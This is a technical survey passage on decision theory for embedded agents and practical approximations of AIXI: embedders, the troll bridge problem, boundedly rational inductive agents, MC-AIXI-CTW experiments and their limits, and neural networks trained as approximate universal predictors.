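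The agent still has to learn which embedder describes its situation. In *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018), it starts with a finite list of embedders and proceeds as follows.

1. Put the agent itself into each embedder and compare the expected reward with the expected reward in the real problem. Discard any embedder for which the two differ by more than a small tolerance, which shrinks over time. This is the "reality filter".
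2. For each remaining embedder, work out the expected reward from copying the best strategy in it.
3. Choose the embedder that promises most, and copy the best strategy in that one.

If the chosen embedder promised too much, the real reward is disappointing, and the embedder is less likely to pass the filter next time.

The method's main success is in solving a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent gets $1,000 for taking action 2, plus $1 million times the inductor's probability that it takes action 1. An exploring agent learns to take action 2 and ends up with about $1,000. But in the correct embedder, putting in "always take action 1" also changes the prediction, so this strategy earns about $1 million and the agent learns to copy it.

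The list of embedders has to be finite, which is a severe restriction. Suppose a button gives electric shocks, and for every $n$ there is an embedder in which the shocks stop after $n$ presses and the button pays out forever. An agent that considered all of these embedders would keep pressing, because there would always be an optimistic one left. The method also treats each choice separately, and it doesn't solve the coin problem above.

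*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* (2017) raised a different objection, using the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In one embedder, the opponent studies whatever strategy is in the slot and adapts to it, so "always go straight" makes the opponent swerve. If two copies of the agent both adopt this embedder, they crash. The 2018 write-up replies that after repeated crashes this embedder would still predict that the opponent swerves, so it would fail the reality filter. But an embedder that distinguishes the agent from a simple program making the same moves could pass the filter and still cause a crash. The original theory excluded such embedders with a continuity condition.

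The write-up also refutes the original theorem that the agent does at least as well as every strategy it can copy. In one counterexample, an opponent works out which of two boxes the agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, which is worth $10 to the agent. The agent ends up taking each box about half the time and earns about $5 a round, while always taking the same box would have earned about $505. A weaker conjecture, limited to problems in which the agent can't regret its choice in this way, was still open in 2018, and the author suspected it was false.

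In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give a more general reason to doubt embedders. They argue that an agent inside its environment has to optimise something that isn't a function of its actions. A real agent occupies one place in the world, and no part of the world is marked as the place where other strategies could be substituted.

### The troll bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents a problem in which an agent's logical reasoning leads it to a bad decision. He credits the results to Eisenstat. The agent earns 10 if it crosses a bridge and 0 if it stays. If it crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

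In the probabilistic version, the agent gives probability 0 to anything its axioms refute. It normally takes the action with the higher expected reward and stays if the expected rewards are equal. But an added rule, called the chicken rule, makes it cross if its probability of crossing is 0 and stay if its probability of staying is 0. Without this rule, an agent could prove that it won't take some action and reject the action for that reason alone. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

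The agent does not cross, although it seems that it should, since a reasonable agent would cross for the reward and not because of the rule. The following argument shows why it does not.

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, and suppose that the agent crosses anyway.
2. Given the proof, the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it didn't cross for the reward.
3. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge, and the reward is −10.
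4. Therefore, if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.

Löb's theorem states that if a system such as Peano arithmetic proves "if X has a proof, then X is true", it also proves X. The axioms therefore prove that crossing leads to −10, and the agent stays. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion.

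A logical inductor with exploration is no safer if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that such an agent may cross for a long time, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the argument and stops crossing.

One commenter found the agent's reasoning sane, because an agent that crosses only if it has proved crossing to be good might well conclude that crossing would reveal a fault in its logic. Demski answers with a chess example. A player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but decides it is a mistake because only bad players sacrifice their queen and a bad player would bungle the checkmate. This reasoning is circular, because the player assumes the sacrifice is bad in order to predict the bungled checkmate that would make it bad. The commenter's defence is also weaker for the probabilistic agent, which doesn't need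 a proof before it acts and could cross as a calculated risk.

Making the inductor respond less sharply to proofs can block step 2. Demski considers this unprincipled, since improving the agent's logic would then make its decisions worse. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he instead looks for a solution in which anything the agent proves gets probability 1. He notes that causal decision theory passes the test easily, because it doesn't treat crossing as evidence about the agent's own logic. An agent using it would need a satisfactory account of what its actions cause, including their effects on predictions of its behaviour.

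### Hypotheses that make promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines rewards only for the options an agent picks, which avoids the question of what an untaken action would have earned. In each round, the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one, announces an estimate of the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory can use any list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a given time limit. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions.

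**No overestimation.** Write $e_t$ for the agent's estimate and $r_t$ for its reward in round $t$. The average

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t)$$

must not stay above any positive number as $T$ grows.

The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate. Coverage requires the agent to have grounds for rejecting a hypothesis infinitely often. The agent must test the hypothesis by taking the recommended option in some rounds, and the hypothesis's record, the sum of rewards minus promises over these tests, must tend to minus infinity along the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

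Neither condition is useful alone, because an agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, however badly it chooses, and can avoid rejecting any hypothesis by always estimating 1. Together they solve the choice between $5 and $10. The hypothesis "take $10 and get 1" is correct in every test, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. After that the agent's estimate must be 1, and to avoid overestimating, it must earn 1 on average. It therefore takes the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds, even if another hypothesis wrongly values the $10 at nothing.

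### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it predicts, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and adopts that bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that recommends taking the $5 and predicts a reward of 0.9, when the actual reward is 0.5, loses 0.4 each time it wins with its full bid, so its wealth soon falls too low for it to bid that much.

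Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance. Its total allowance grows without limit, so bad luck never excludes a hypothesis forever, but the amount distributed per round shrinks to zero. Suppose all hypotheses together receive $1/t$ in round $t$. After a million rounds they have received about 14.4 in total. Since wealth never falls below zero, the winners' total payments can exceed their total rewards by at most 14.4, or about 0.000014 per round. The average reward lost to testing overoptimistic hypotheses therefore approaches zero, while the average loss from exploring at a fixed rate of 1% does not shrink.

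If every hypothesis needs at most on the order of $t^2$ steps in round $t$, the agent needs on the order of $t^2$ steps times a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that this extra factor is necessary whenever the agent infinitely often has at least two options and an estimate below 1. These bounds leave out constant factors, so they don't show that the auction would be fast on a real computer.

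### What the agent learns to earn

Suppose an efficient program can identify, in each round, an option and a reward that the agent is sure to get by taking it. One theorem shows that the agent's average reward will then, in the limit, be at least the average of these guaranteed rewards. This protects the agent from schemes that repeatedly extract money from it.

The theorem also covers a problem that a deterministic agent with perfect logical knowledge cannot solve. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the 0.5, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice would know that the other option was better, and would switch. A BRIA learns to take the 0.5 because the hypothesis that predicts this payoff is always right. Theories that minimise regret compare the agent's reward with what the other option would have paid, and by that measure the BRIA loses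 0.5 in every round. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard because the agent can never collect the 1.

Suppose the agent must choose between an unpredictable option, whose reward is the $2^t$-th binary digit of π, and an option with a known reward. If these digits are pseudorandom and half of them are 1s, the agent learns to earn at least 0.5 on average from problems that offer the digit. It therefore learns to prefer a sure 0.6 to the digit, and the digit to a sure 0.4. The only recommendation from Bayesian decision theory is to calculate the digit.

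The last theorem is about games between two such agents. In the limit, each player's average reward is at least what it can guarantee with a fixed action, whatever the other does. Conversely, for any pattern of play that gives both players more than this, there are BRIAs that converge to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, defecting guarantees 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so two BRIAs can learn to cooperate. This can happen if they test hypotheses in the same rare rounds. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 4 for defecting is then tested while the opponent is also defecting, so the reward is only 1, which counts against the hypothesis.

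This shows cooperation is possible but gives no reason to expect it. The same theorem allows play in which both players defect 99% of the time, because their average payoff of 1.02 is still above 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. Their theory's guarantees all hold only in the limit, so nobody can use it to decide how to spend ten hours of computing time, or at what odds to bet on an unproved conjecture today. They don't know how to add the coherence that logical inductors have, or whether the theory can help build better practical systems. They considered maximising expected reward with a logical inductor, but rejected it because of the problem with untaken actions. They conjecture that inductors with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build BRIAs, though they don't think rationality should require an agent to randomise.

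### How this guarantee differs from AIXI's

AIXI is optimal relative to its own mixture of environments. This holds from the first cycle, but the mixture's weights may be bad. A BRIA has no such mixture. Its guarantee compares the rewards it actually receives with what the hypotheses on its list can reliably promise, and it may do badly for any finite length of time. AIXI may stop exploring too early, while a BRIA must keep testing any hypothesis that continues to promise more than the BRIA's own estimate. It can therefore enter a trap if a hypothesis promises a high reward there.

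The larger difference is that a BRIA doesn't plan. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.6 but nothing in the next round, while the other gives 0.5 and leaves the same choice open. Taking the 0.6 whenever possible averages 0.3 per round, and always taking the 0.5 averages 0.5. A BRIA learns to take the 0.6 because the hypothesis that predicts this reward is right every time. Once AIXI has learned the rules, it takes the 0.5 until the last cycle. AIXI values each action by assuming it will choose the best action in every later cycle, whereas a BRIA assumes nothing about its later choices because they don't affect the reward it is trying to predict.

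A BRIA can handle environments that contain a copy of its program, as long as the consequences of its choice arrive in the same round. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a smaller prize. A BRIA learns to leave the smaller prize because it gets the million whenever it does. But in a repeated version of the earlier precommitment game, a BRIA, like AIXI*tl*, would take the coin because the scanner's payment belongs to an earlier round.

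The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues do plan over many steps while treating themselves as part of the world. A member of the team lists Demski and Garrabrant's work among its inspirations. But the agents' universal predictor is uncomputable, while the auction takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses it compares.

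## Experiments with agents built on context trees

Nobody can run AIXI*tl* at a useful size, and the auction agent does not plan. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) keeps both AIXI's predictor and its planner but makes each small enough to run on a workstation. Its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over all context trees up to some depth $D$, and the full search through actions and percepts with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures. The experiments with this agent were the first real test of whether AIXI could be turned into working software.

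### Predicting from recent bits

The agent writes every action, observation and reward as a string of bits. A prediction suffix tree gives a probability for the next bit that depends only on the most recent bits. For example, one small tree predicts a 1 with probability 0.1 if the last bit was a 1. If the last bit was a 0, the probability also depends on the bit before it, and is 0.3 after 10 and 0.5 after 00. The recent bits that the tree uses are called the context, and each context leads to a leaf with its own probability.

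The agent learns these probabilities by counting. If a 1 has followed some context $a$ times and a 0 has followed it $b$ times, the estimated probability of another 1 is

$$\frac{a + 1/2}{a + b + 1}.$$

With no data, the estimated probability of a 1 is one half, and after three 1s and no 0s it is 3.5/4, or 0.875. It never reaches 0 or 1, so a single unexpected bit can't give the agent an infinite log loss.

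The agent doesn't know in advance which tree is right, so it averages over all of them. There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, 26 of depth at most 3 and 458,330 of depth at most 5. A tree's weight is $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is the number of bits needed to describe its shape. The description uses one bit at each node to record whether the tree splits there, and none at the maximum depth, where it can't split. Simpler trees therefore get more weight, as shorter programs do in AIXI.

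Listing the trees would take far too long. Context tree weighting (CTW), which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, calculates the exact average by a recursion. At each node $n$, let $P_{KT}(n)$ be the probability that the counting rule gives to all the bits seen so far in that context. The weighted probability is

$$P_w(n) = \tfrac12 P_{KT}(n) + \tfrac12 P_w(n0)\,P_w(n1),$$

where $n0$ and $n1$ are the two contexts that are one bit longer. At the maximum depth, $P_w(n)$ is simply $P_{KT}(n)$. The first half of the formula covers the trees that stop at this node, and the other half covers those that split.

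Here is the calculation for a depth of 1, where there are only two trees. Suppose the history starts with a 0 as context and continues 1, 0, 1, 0.

- The tree that ignores the context has seen two 1s and two 0s. The counting rule gives this sequence a probability of $\frac12 \cdot \frac14 \cdot \frac12 \cdot \frac38 = \frac{3}{128}$.
- The tree that looks at the last bit has seen 1, 1 after a 0, and 0, 0 after a 1. Each pair has probability $\frac12 \cdot \frac34 = \frac38$, and their product is $\frac{9}{64} = \frac{18}{128}$.

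Both trees started with a weight of one half, so after four bits their weights are 3/21 and 18/21, or 1/7 and 6/7. The last bit was a 0. The tree that ignores it gives a 1 a probability of 1/2, and the tree that uses it gives 2.5/3, or 5/6. The forecast is therefore

$$\tfrac17 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac67 \cdot \tfrac56 = \tfrac{11}{14} \approx 0.79.$$

After only four bits, the average already leans strongly towards the pattern of alternating bits.

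With deeper trees, the multiplication in the recursion saves a lot of computation. If there are 677 possible subtrees on each side of a split, multiplying the two averages covers all 458,329 combinations. A new bit changes the counts only at the nodes for its own context, from the root down to depth $D$. At $D = 96$, only 97 nodes change, although there are roughly 2 to the power of $2^{96}$ trees. The time per bit does not grow as the agent runs longer, but the memory for the counts does.

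Veness and colleagues changed CTW in two ways to use it in an agent. The agent uses the bits of an action as context but doesn't predict or count them, which matches how AIXI treats actions as inputs. It also keeps a separate tree for each bit of the percept, because with a single tree it could confuse a bit that describes a wall with a reward bit.

CTW has a guarantee like that of the universal semimeasure $M$, but for a much smaller class. Suppose a tree with $L$ leaves and fixed probabilities generates the bits. After $n$ bits, with $n$ at least $L$, the expected excess log loss is at most

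$$\Gamma + L\left(\tfrac12 \log_2 \tfrac{n}{L} + 1\right).$$

The first term is the number of extra bits needed to find the tree, and the second is the number needed to learn the probability at each leaf. For a tree with 4 leaves and 4,000 bits of data, the total is at most about 31 bits.

### Planning with sampled futures

To choose an action, the agent simulates possible futures. In each simulation, it alternates between picking an action and drawing a percept from the context trees until it reaches the horizon $m$. It stores the futures it has visited in a search tree, with the average total reward that followed each action. When a simulation leaves the stored tree, the agent adds one new node and picks actions at random up to the horizon. After the last simulation, it takes the action with the highest average.

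The search should spend most of its time on promising actions without neglecting the others. At history $h$, the agent first tries every action once. It then picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}},$$

where $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward after that action and $m$ is the number of cycles left to the horizon. Rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the first term has a fixed scale. $T$ counts the visits, and $C$ sets how much the agent explores within its imagination. Suppose $C = 1$ and the agent has visited $h$ 100 times. One action has a scaled average of 0.6 after 90 tries, and another has 0.4 after 10. Their totals are 0.83 and 1.08, so the next simulation tries the action that looks worse but has had fewer tries.

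As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the values that an exact search would find with the same model. The simulated percepts also update the context trees, and the agent reverses these updates afterwards. The agent can therefore foresee that an action will teach it something useful, as AIXI does in the example with the lamp, if the benefit arrives before the horizon.

In practice the horizon was between 2 and 12 cycles, which is too short for much deliberate exploration. Veness and colleagues therefore added random actions, which became rarer over time. In noughts and crosses, the settings still gave a 61% chance of a random action after 500,000 cycles. They measured performance over a separate 5,000 cycles without random actions.

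They also argue that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible in environments that depend only on a limited number of recent cycles and allow the agent to recover from every mistake. They concede that this argument "isn't completely rigorous", because the agent's class of models is uncountable and the theorem they use covers only countable classes.

### Eight small problems

Most of the test problems came from earlier research on agents that can see only part of their situation. In the 1d maze, the agent looks for one rewarding cell out of four, and every cell looks the same. In the cheese maze, a mouse senses only the walls around it. In Tiger, the agent chooses between a door with gold behind it (+10) and one with a tiger (−100). It can also listen for the tiger (−1), which identifies the correct door 85% of the time. In the extended version, the gold is worth 30, but the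 agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and must stand up to open a door. The agent also played noughts and crosses against a random opponent, rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable one, and three-card Kuhn poker against one playing an equilibrium strategy.

The table gives the resources that Veness and colleagues list for optimal or nearly optimal play. "Memory" is $D$ divided by the number of bits in one cycle.

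| Task | $D$ | Memory (cycles) | Experience (cycles) | Simulations per move | Average reward | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 32 | 11 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 96 | 9 | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | |
| Tiger | 96 | 9 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Extended Tiger | 96 | 7 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | 4.8 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 96 | 24 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
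| Noughts and crosses | 64 | 3 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | below 0.67 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 5 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 42 | 5 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.056 |

Veness and colleagues state a numerical optimum only for Kuhn poker, 1/18 per round. The other reference values follow from the rules. In noughts and crosses, for instance, a win gives a reward of 2 and takes at least three moves, so nobody can average more than 0.67 per move. In the grid, a player who alternates between right and down needs about 4.1 moves to reach the rewarding corner.

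In rock-paper-scissors, the agent learned a strategy that isn't obvious. The opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best response is to keep playing scissors until rock beats it, and then to play paper for a certain win. Scissors has an average reward of zero against random play and loses to rock a third of the time, so there are on average three rounds of scissors before each certain win. The best possible average reward is therefore 0.25 per round, which the agent reached.

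In Tiger, a good rule is to listen until one side is ahead by two reports and then open the other door. This rule earns about 1.08 per cycle. The agent earned 1.12, a difference that chance could explain. In the extended version, the agent earned 3.97, while the same rule earns about 4.8 if standing up carries a penalty of 1, as listening does.

Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with U-Tree, which divides its model of the world into more states when the data seem to require it, and with Active-LZ, which is based on a compression method. MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as both wherever they could run. U-Tree was so slow that Veness and colleagues limited it to 50,000 cycles, or two days of training, per task. Active-LZ could not play noughts and crosses in reasonable time because it goes through every possible percept in each cycle. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*,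 an earlier and shorter paper by Veness, Ng and colleagues, reports that their agent played rock-paper-scissors optimally within a million cycles, while the published results for Active-LZ were still suboptimal after 100 million.

These comparisons favour the agent, but Veness and colleagues set $D$, the horizon and the rate of random actions by hand for each task. They also had to write their own version of U-Tree because no public one existed, though they tuned it for each task too.

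The tasks also tested prediction more than planning. Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a much simpler planner, which tries each action, continues at random and averages the results. This planner scored −0.97 in Extended Tiger, where the tree search scored 3.97, and 0.20 in rock-paper-scissors, where the tree search scored 0.25. On the other six tasks, the two scores differed by at most 0.03. So most of these results show that the context trees had learned an accurate model, but provide little evidence about the quality of the search.

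### Pac-Man with sixteen bits of sight

The largest task was a version of Pac-Man on the original maze, with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent did not know the layout or see the screen. Each observation had 16 bits: four for the walls next to the agent, four for ghosts in its line of sight, four for food in its line of sight, three for the smell of food nearby, and one for whether a power pill was active. The agent lost 1 point for each move, 10 for running into a wall and 50 for being caught. It gained 10 points for each food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze.

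With 500 simulations per move and a horizon of four cycles, the agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Its score improved with more experience and more simulations. The best possible score is unknown, and the comparison with U-Tree and Active-LZ covers only the eight smaller tasks, so we can't judge how good this performance was.

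The agent may have trouble in corridors because its context and planning horizon are too short. One cycle of Pac-Man takes 26 bits, so a context of 96 bits covers less than four cycles. In a long corridor, the last four observations may all be the same, and the agent then can't tell how far it has come. With a horizon of four, it also can't plan a route to food ten steps away.

### Attempts at larger problems

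Later work enlarged the class of models while still averaging over them exactly. In 2013 and 2014, Marc Bellemare, Veness and others published methods that learn how to divide an image into regions, or that let a tree skip irrelevant parts of the context. They tested these methods on Atari games, using the screen as input. The tests mainly measured how well the models predicted the screen, but an agent also needs to choose good actions.

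AIXIjs, which Aslanides, Leike and Hutter presented in 2017, runs variants of AIXI in a web browser. The agents move through small gridworlds and look for a cell that dispenses reward. In one set of experiments, the agent knows the whole maze except for the location of that cell, so it has little to learn. Thompson sampling did worse than AIXI there, because an agent that picks one possible location, walks to it and waits is slow to search the maze. If the location lies beyond its planning horizon, the agent has no reason to set off. The demonstrations are useful for comparing variants of AIXI, but they don't test whether any of them can learn a complicated world.

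Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, describe Φ-AIXI-CTW, an agent whose context consists of answers to yes-or-no questions about the whole history instead of the most recent bits. A question might be whether the infection rate is above some level, or whether the agent has taken a certain action in more than half of the last ten cycles. CTW still works because its recursion doesn't depend on where the bits come from. With $D$ questions, it still averages over about $2^{2^D}$ models in time proportional to $D$.

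The main test was to control an epidemic simulated on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 links between them, taken from a record of emails. Each person was susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and the agent saw only the results of imperfect tests on some of them. It could do nothing, or vaccinate or quarantine part of the population, chosen by how central each person was in the network. The agent lost 1 point of reward for each person quarantined, 0.5 for each person vaccinated, and 1 or 10 for each positive test, depending on the experiment. It gained 2 points per person for ending the epidemic.

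With a penalty of 10 per positive test and a weak vaccine, the agent learned to quarantine almost all the time and ended the epidemic quickly. With a stronger vaccine, it vaccinated almost all the time, quarantined occasionally, and ended the epidemic less quickly. With a penalty of 1 and the weak vaccine, its behaviour looked nearly random but earned more reward than random actions would. The two baselines, U-Tree and a similar method called PARSS-DT, did not improve.

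Yang-Zhao and colleagues gave the agent a lot of help, including the contact network and the general form of the disease model, though not its parameters. They used hand-written rules to generate 1,489 questions, most of them about the agent's recent actions and the infection rate in different parts of the network. A selection procedure then kept between 23 and 34 of these, favoring questions whose answers help to predict the reward. The agent had similar help in the four smaller tasks. In one of them, a bet tends to win only when the current cycle number is a multiple of certain numbers, and the list of questions included whether it is a multiple of $j$, for various values of $j$.

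The baselines chose from the same questions, so the comparison is fair. But both baselines are decision-tree methods, one of them from 1996, and the agent's policy in the first experiment is close to the simple rule "always quarantine". Comparing the agent with that rule, or with a neural network, would better test whether the method is useful.

If the list of questions chosen at the start lacks the one that matters, no amount of data will correct the model. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, let a person add new models while the agent is running. A new model has no track record, so their agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, decides how far to trust it by treating it as if its past log loss had been the same as the agent's own.

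Suppose the agent adds a new model when its own cumulative log loss is 100 nats and its best existing model's is 95. If both models have the same initial weight, the new one enters with a factor of $e^{-100}$ against $e^{-95}$, so it has little influence at first. If it then loses half a nat less per cycle than the old one, it catches up after ten cycles. When the agent runs out of memory for models, it must permanently remove an old one.

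In each cycle, every model estimates the value of each action, assuming that the agent will follow that model's own policy afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted average. This takes less computation than AIXI's planning. However, if each policy is the best one according to its own model, the estimates assume that the agent will act correctly from the next cycle on. Unlike AIXI, the agent then has no reason to give up reward to find out which model is right.

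Yang-Zhao and colleagues report that the agent adapted quickly to new knowledge on several tasks, including the epidemic, and call it "the richest direct approximation of AIXI to date". They also prove that its performance approaches that of the best available sequence of models. This agent depends the most on outside help of all these agents, because the method assumes that somebody will supply good models. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a slightly modified version and suggests that a program that constructs new features could replace that person.

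In 2026, Kim and Lee tested AIQI-CTW on three of the small problems that Veness and colleagues had first used to test MC-AIXI-CTW.

### Why the agents do poorly on harder problems

The best-supported cause is the class of models. Veness and colleagues write that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound, and that it will do badly whenever a tree of limited depth can't predict the environment. This can happen even in a very simple environment. Suppose the 4-by-4 grid gave a reward in every 30th cycle, whatever the agent did. A short program describes this rule, so AIXI would learn it quickly. But a context of 96 bits covers only 24 cycles. Once the last reward is no longer in the context, nothing there distinguishes the 25th cycle after it from the 30th, so the tree can only give the reward a chance of about one in six.

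The same problem appeared in the epidemic experiment. After two vaccinations, a further one has no effect, but the agent kept vaccinating the same people. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that none of their questions captured how often a group had already been vaccinated. They also ran the agent with questions that a random forest, a standard method, had selected from the same list. With those questions, the agent learned nothing and its reward fell. The predictor and the planner were the same in both runs, so the choice of questions must have caused the difference.

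A tree also has no way to represent an object. If a ball moves one pixel to the right in every frame, a person needs to notice this only once. A context tree has to learn it separately for each position of the ball, since each position is a different context.

The next cause is the amount of data needed. Each additional bit of context can double the number of leaves, and every leaf starts with no data. If the next bit depends in an arbitrary way on the last 20 bits, the tree needs about a million leaves, and for the first million bits the bound on its loss is no better than for random guessing. Consistent with this, the agent needed 5 million rounds to play well in a three-card poker game and half a million cycles for noughts and crosses. In the earlier paper, Veness and colleagues say that the main difficulty in noughts and crosses was learning not to lose immediately by making an illegal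 move. The rule against using an occupied square is simple, but the agent had to learn it for each square and in many positions.

Weighting the trees reduces this problem but does not solve it. Simple trees start with more weight, so the agent relies on short contexts until it has enough data for longer ones. Veness and colleagues give this as one reason their agent learned faster than Active-LZ, which also needs data for every context.

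Planning also takes a lot of computation. The agent took over 10 seconds per move in Tiger, a game with three actions. In Pac-Man, one simulation of four cycles updates about 10,000 nodes, so choosing a move with 500 simulations takes about 5 million updates. The number of updates rises steeply with the size of the observation, because each bit of a percept has its own tree, whose context also includes the earlier bits of the same percept. To predict a black-and-white screen of 84 by 84 pixels from the previous one, the trees would need a context of at least 7,056 bits. Simulating one such screen would take about 75 million updates.

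A longer horizon also gives errors in the model more time to accumulate. If each simulated cycle has a 95% chance of being realistic, four cycles in a row are realistic 81% of the time, but fifty are realistic only 8% of the time. Accordingly, Veness and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the agent's value estimates grows with the cube of the horizon. But this is only an upper bound, and none of the experiments measured how much reward the agent lost from these errors. The evidence for this cause is therefore weaker than the evidence for the limits of the model class.

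The agent also starts every task from nothing and learns from a single stream of experience. It can't read the rules of poker or use what it learned in one maze to explore another. At first it acts almost entirely at random, so most of its early data come from very bad play. This must slow learning, but the experiments don't show by how much, because nobody compared the agent with a copy that had practised on related tasks. The results with dynamic knowledge injection suggest that outside knowledge can partly make up for this.

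The agent can judge what matters only from its reward. In noughts and crosses, it would learn slowly if it were rewarded only for wins and losses, so Veness and colleagues made the task easier by subtracting 3 for every illegal move. In Pac-Man, they also penalised the agent for running into walls. MC-AIXI-CTW learns from every bit it observes, whether or not the bit affects the reward, so it may use much of its experience to learn irrelevant details.

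The later agents have the opposite problem, because Φ-AIXI-CTW selects its questions by how well they predict the reward, and DynamicHedgeAIXI weights its models in the same way. In a game like chess, where the reward is 0 until the end, two models that both predict 0 would keep the same relative weights throughout, even if only one of them correctly predicted how the pieces move. The agent in the epidemic experiments received a reward in every cycle, so those experiments did not test this weakness.

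### What Veness and colleagues set out to show

A defender of this work can reply that Veness and colleagues never promised an agent for difficult real-world problems. They describe AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour when computing time doesn't matter, and compare it to the minimax principle in decision theory. Such a principle can guide the design of algorithms even though it isn't one itself. Before 2009, it was unclear whether AIXI could provide that guidance. Veness and colleagues built an agent whose two parts correspond directly to AIXI's, and it learned eight games and puzzles without knowing their rules.

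The experiments support this reply. They also show that the theory helped in practice, because the preference for simple trees comes from AIXI and explains part of the agent's advantage over Active-LZ. They don't support the shorter paper's stronger claim that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". AIXI can learn any computable environment, while this agent fails if a reward comes every 30 cycles and its context covers only 24.

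Veness and colleagues also expected the agent to improve with more computing power and better components. Some early results supported this. The agent did better in the cheese maze when it continued its simulations with actions it had learned to expect from its own search instead of random ones. A version that ran the search on four to eight processor cores also looked promising. But faster search helps only if the model is good enough, and the model class proved the hardest part to extend. In 2022, Yang-Zhao and colleagues still considered it an open problem whether a good practical approximation of AIXI is possible. They considered their results on the epidemic strong evidence that the theory "can eventually lead to practically useful agents".

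## Neural networks as approximate universal predictors

A neural network can represent much richer patterns than a context tree. Training pushes it towards the predictions that an average over models would make, although the network does not calculate that average.

### Why minimising log loss leads to a Bayesian average

Suppose a network trains on unlabeled sequences from two equally common sources. One prints only 1s and the other flips a fair coin. Three quarters of the sequences begin with a 1, so the network minimizes its log loss on the first bit by giving a 1 a probability of 3/4. Of the sequences that begin with a 1, 5/6 continue with another 1, so that is the best forecast after one 1. After two 1s the best forecast is 9/10, and after any 0 it is 1/2.

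A Bayesian who starts with equal weights on the two sources and updates them after each bit makes the same forecasts as the network. The network can do this by matching how often each symbol follows each history in the training data, without a list of sources or an explicit version of Bayes' rule.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state the general result. Let each source $\nu$ supply a fraction $w_\nu$ of the training sequences, and let $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu \nu$ be the mixture. The expected log loss of a predictor $\rho$ on sequences of length $n$ is then

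$$H(\xi) + D(\xi \,\|\, \rho).$$

The first term is the mixture's own loss, which no predictor can beat. The second is the excess loss, which is never negative and is zero only if $\rho$ agrees with the mixture on every history that can occur. A flexible enough network with perfect training would therefore predict exactly as the mixture does.

Such a network learns in two ways. Training slowly changes its parameters. Afterwards the parameters stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new source from the sequence so far, as when its prediction moves from 3/4 to 5/6 and then to 9/10. This is called in-context learning. The heavy computation happens once, during training, while AIXI*tl* has to run its whole list of programs again in every cycle.

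If the sources are programs chosen by coin flips, so that shorter ones are more likely, the mixture is Solomonoff's predictor. Some programs never stop, so in practice one has to limit their length and running time. The target is then a computable mixture that approaches Solomonoff's as the limits rise.

### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the output of random programs. They sampled the programs from a minimal programming language and limited their memory and running time. They compared transformers with several kinds of recurrent network, in different sizes. They also trained networks on sequences from random context trees and on tasks based on formal grammars, both of which are easier.

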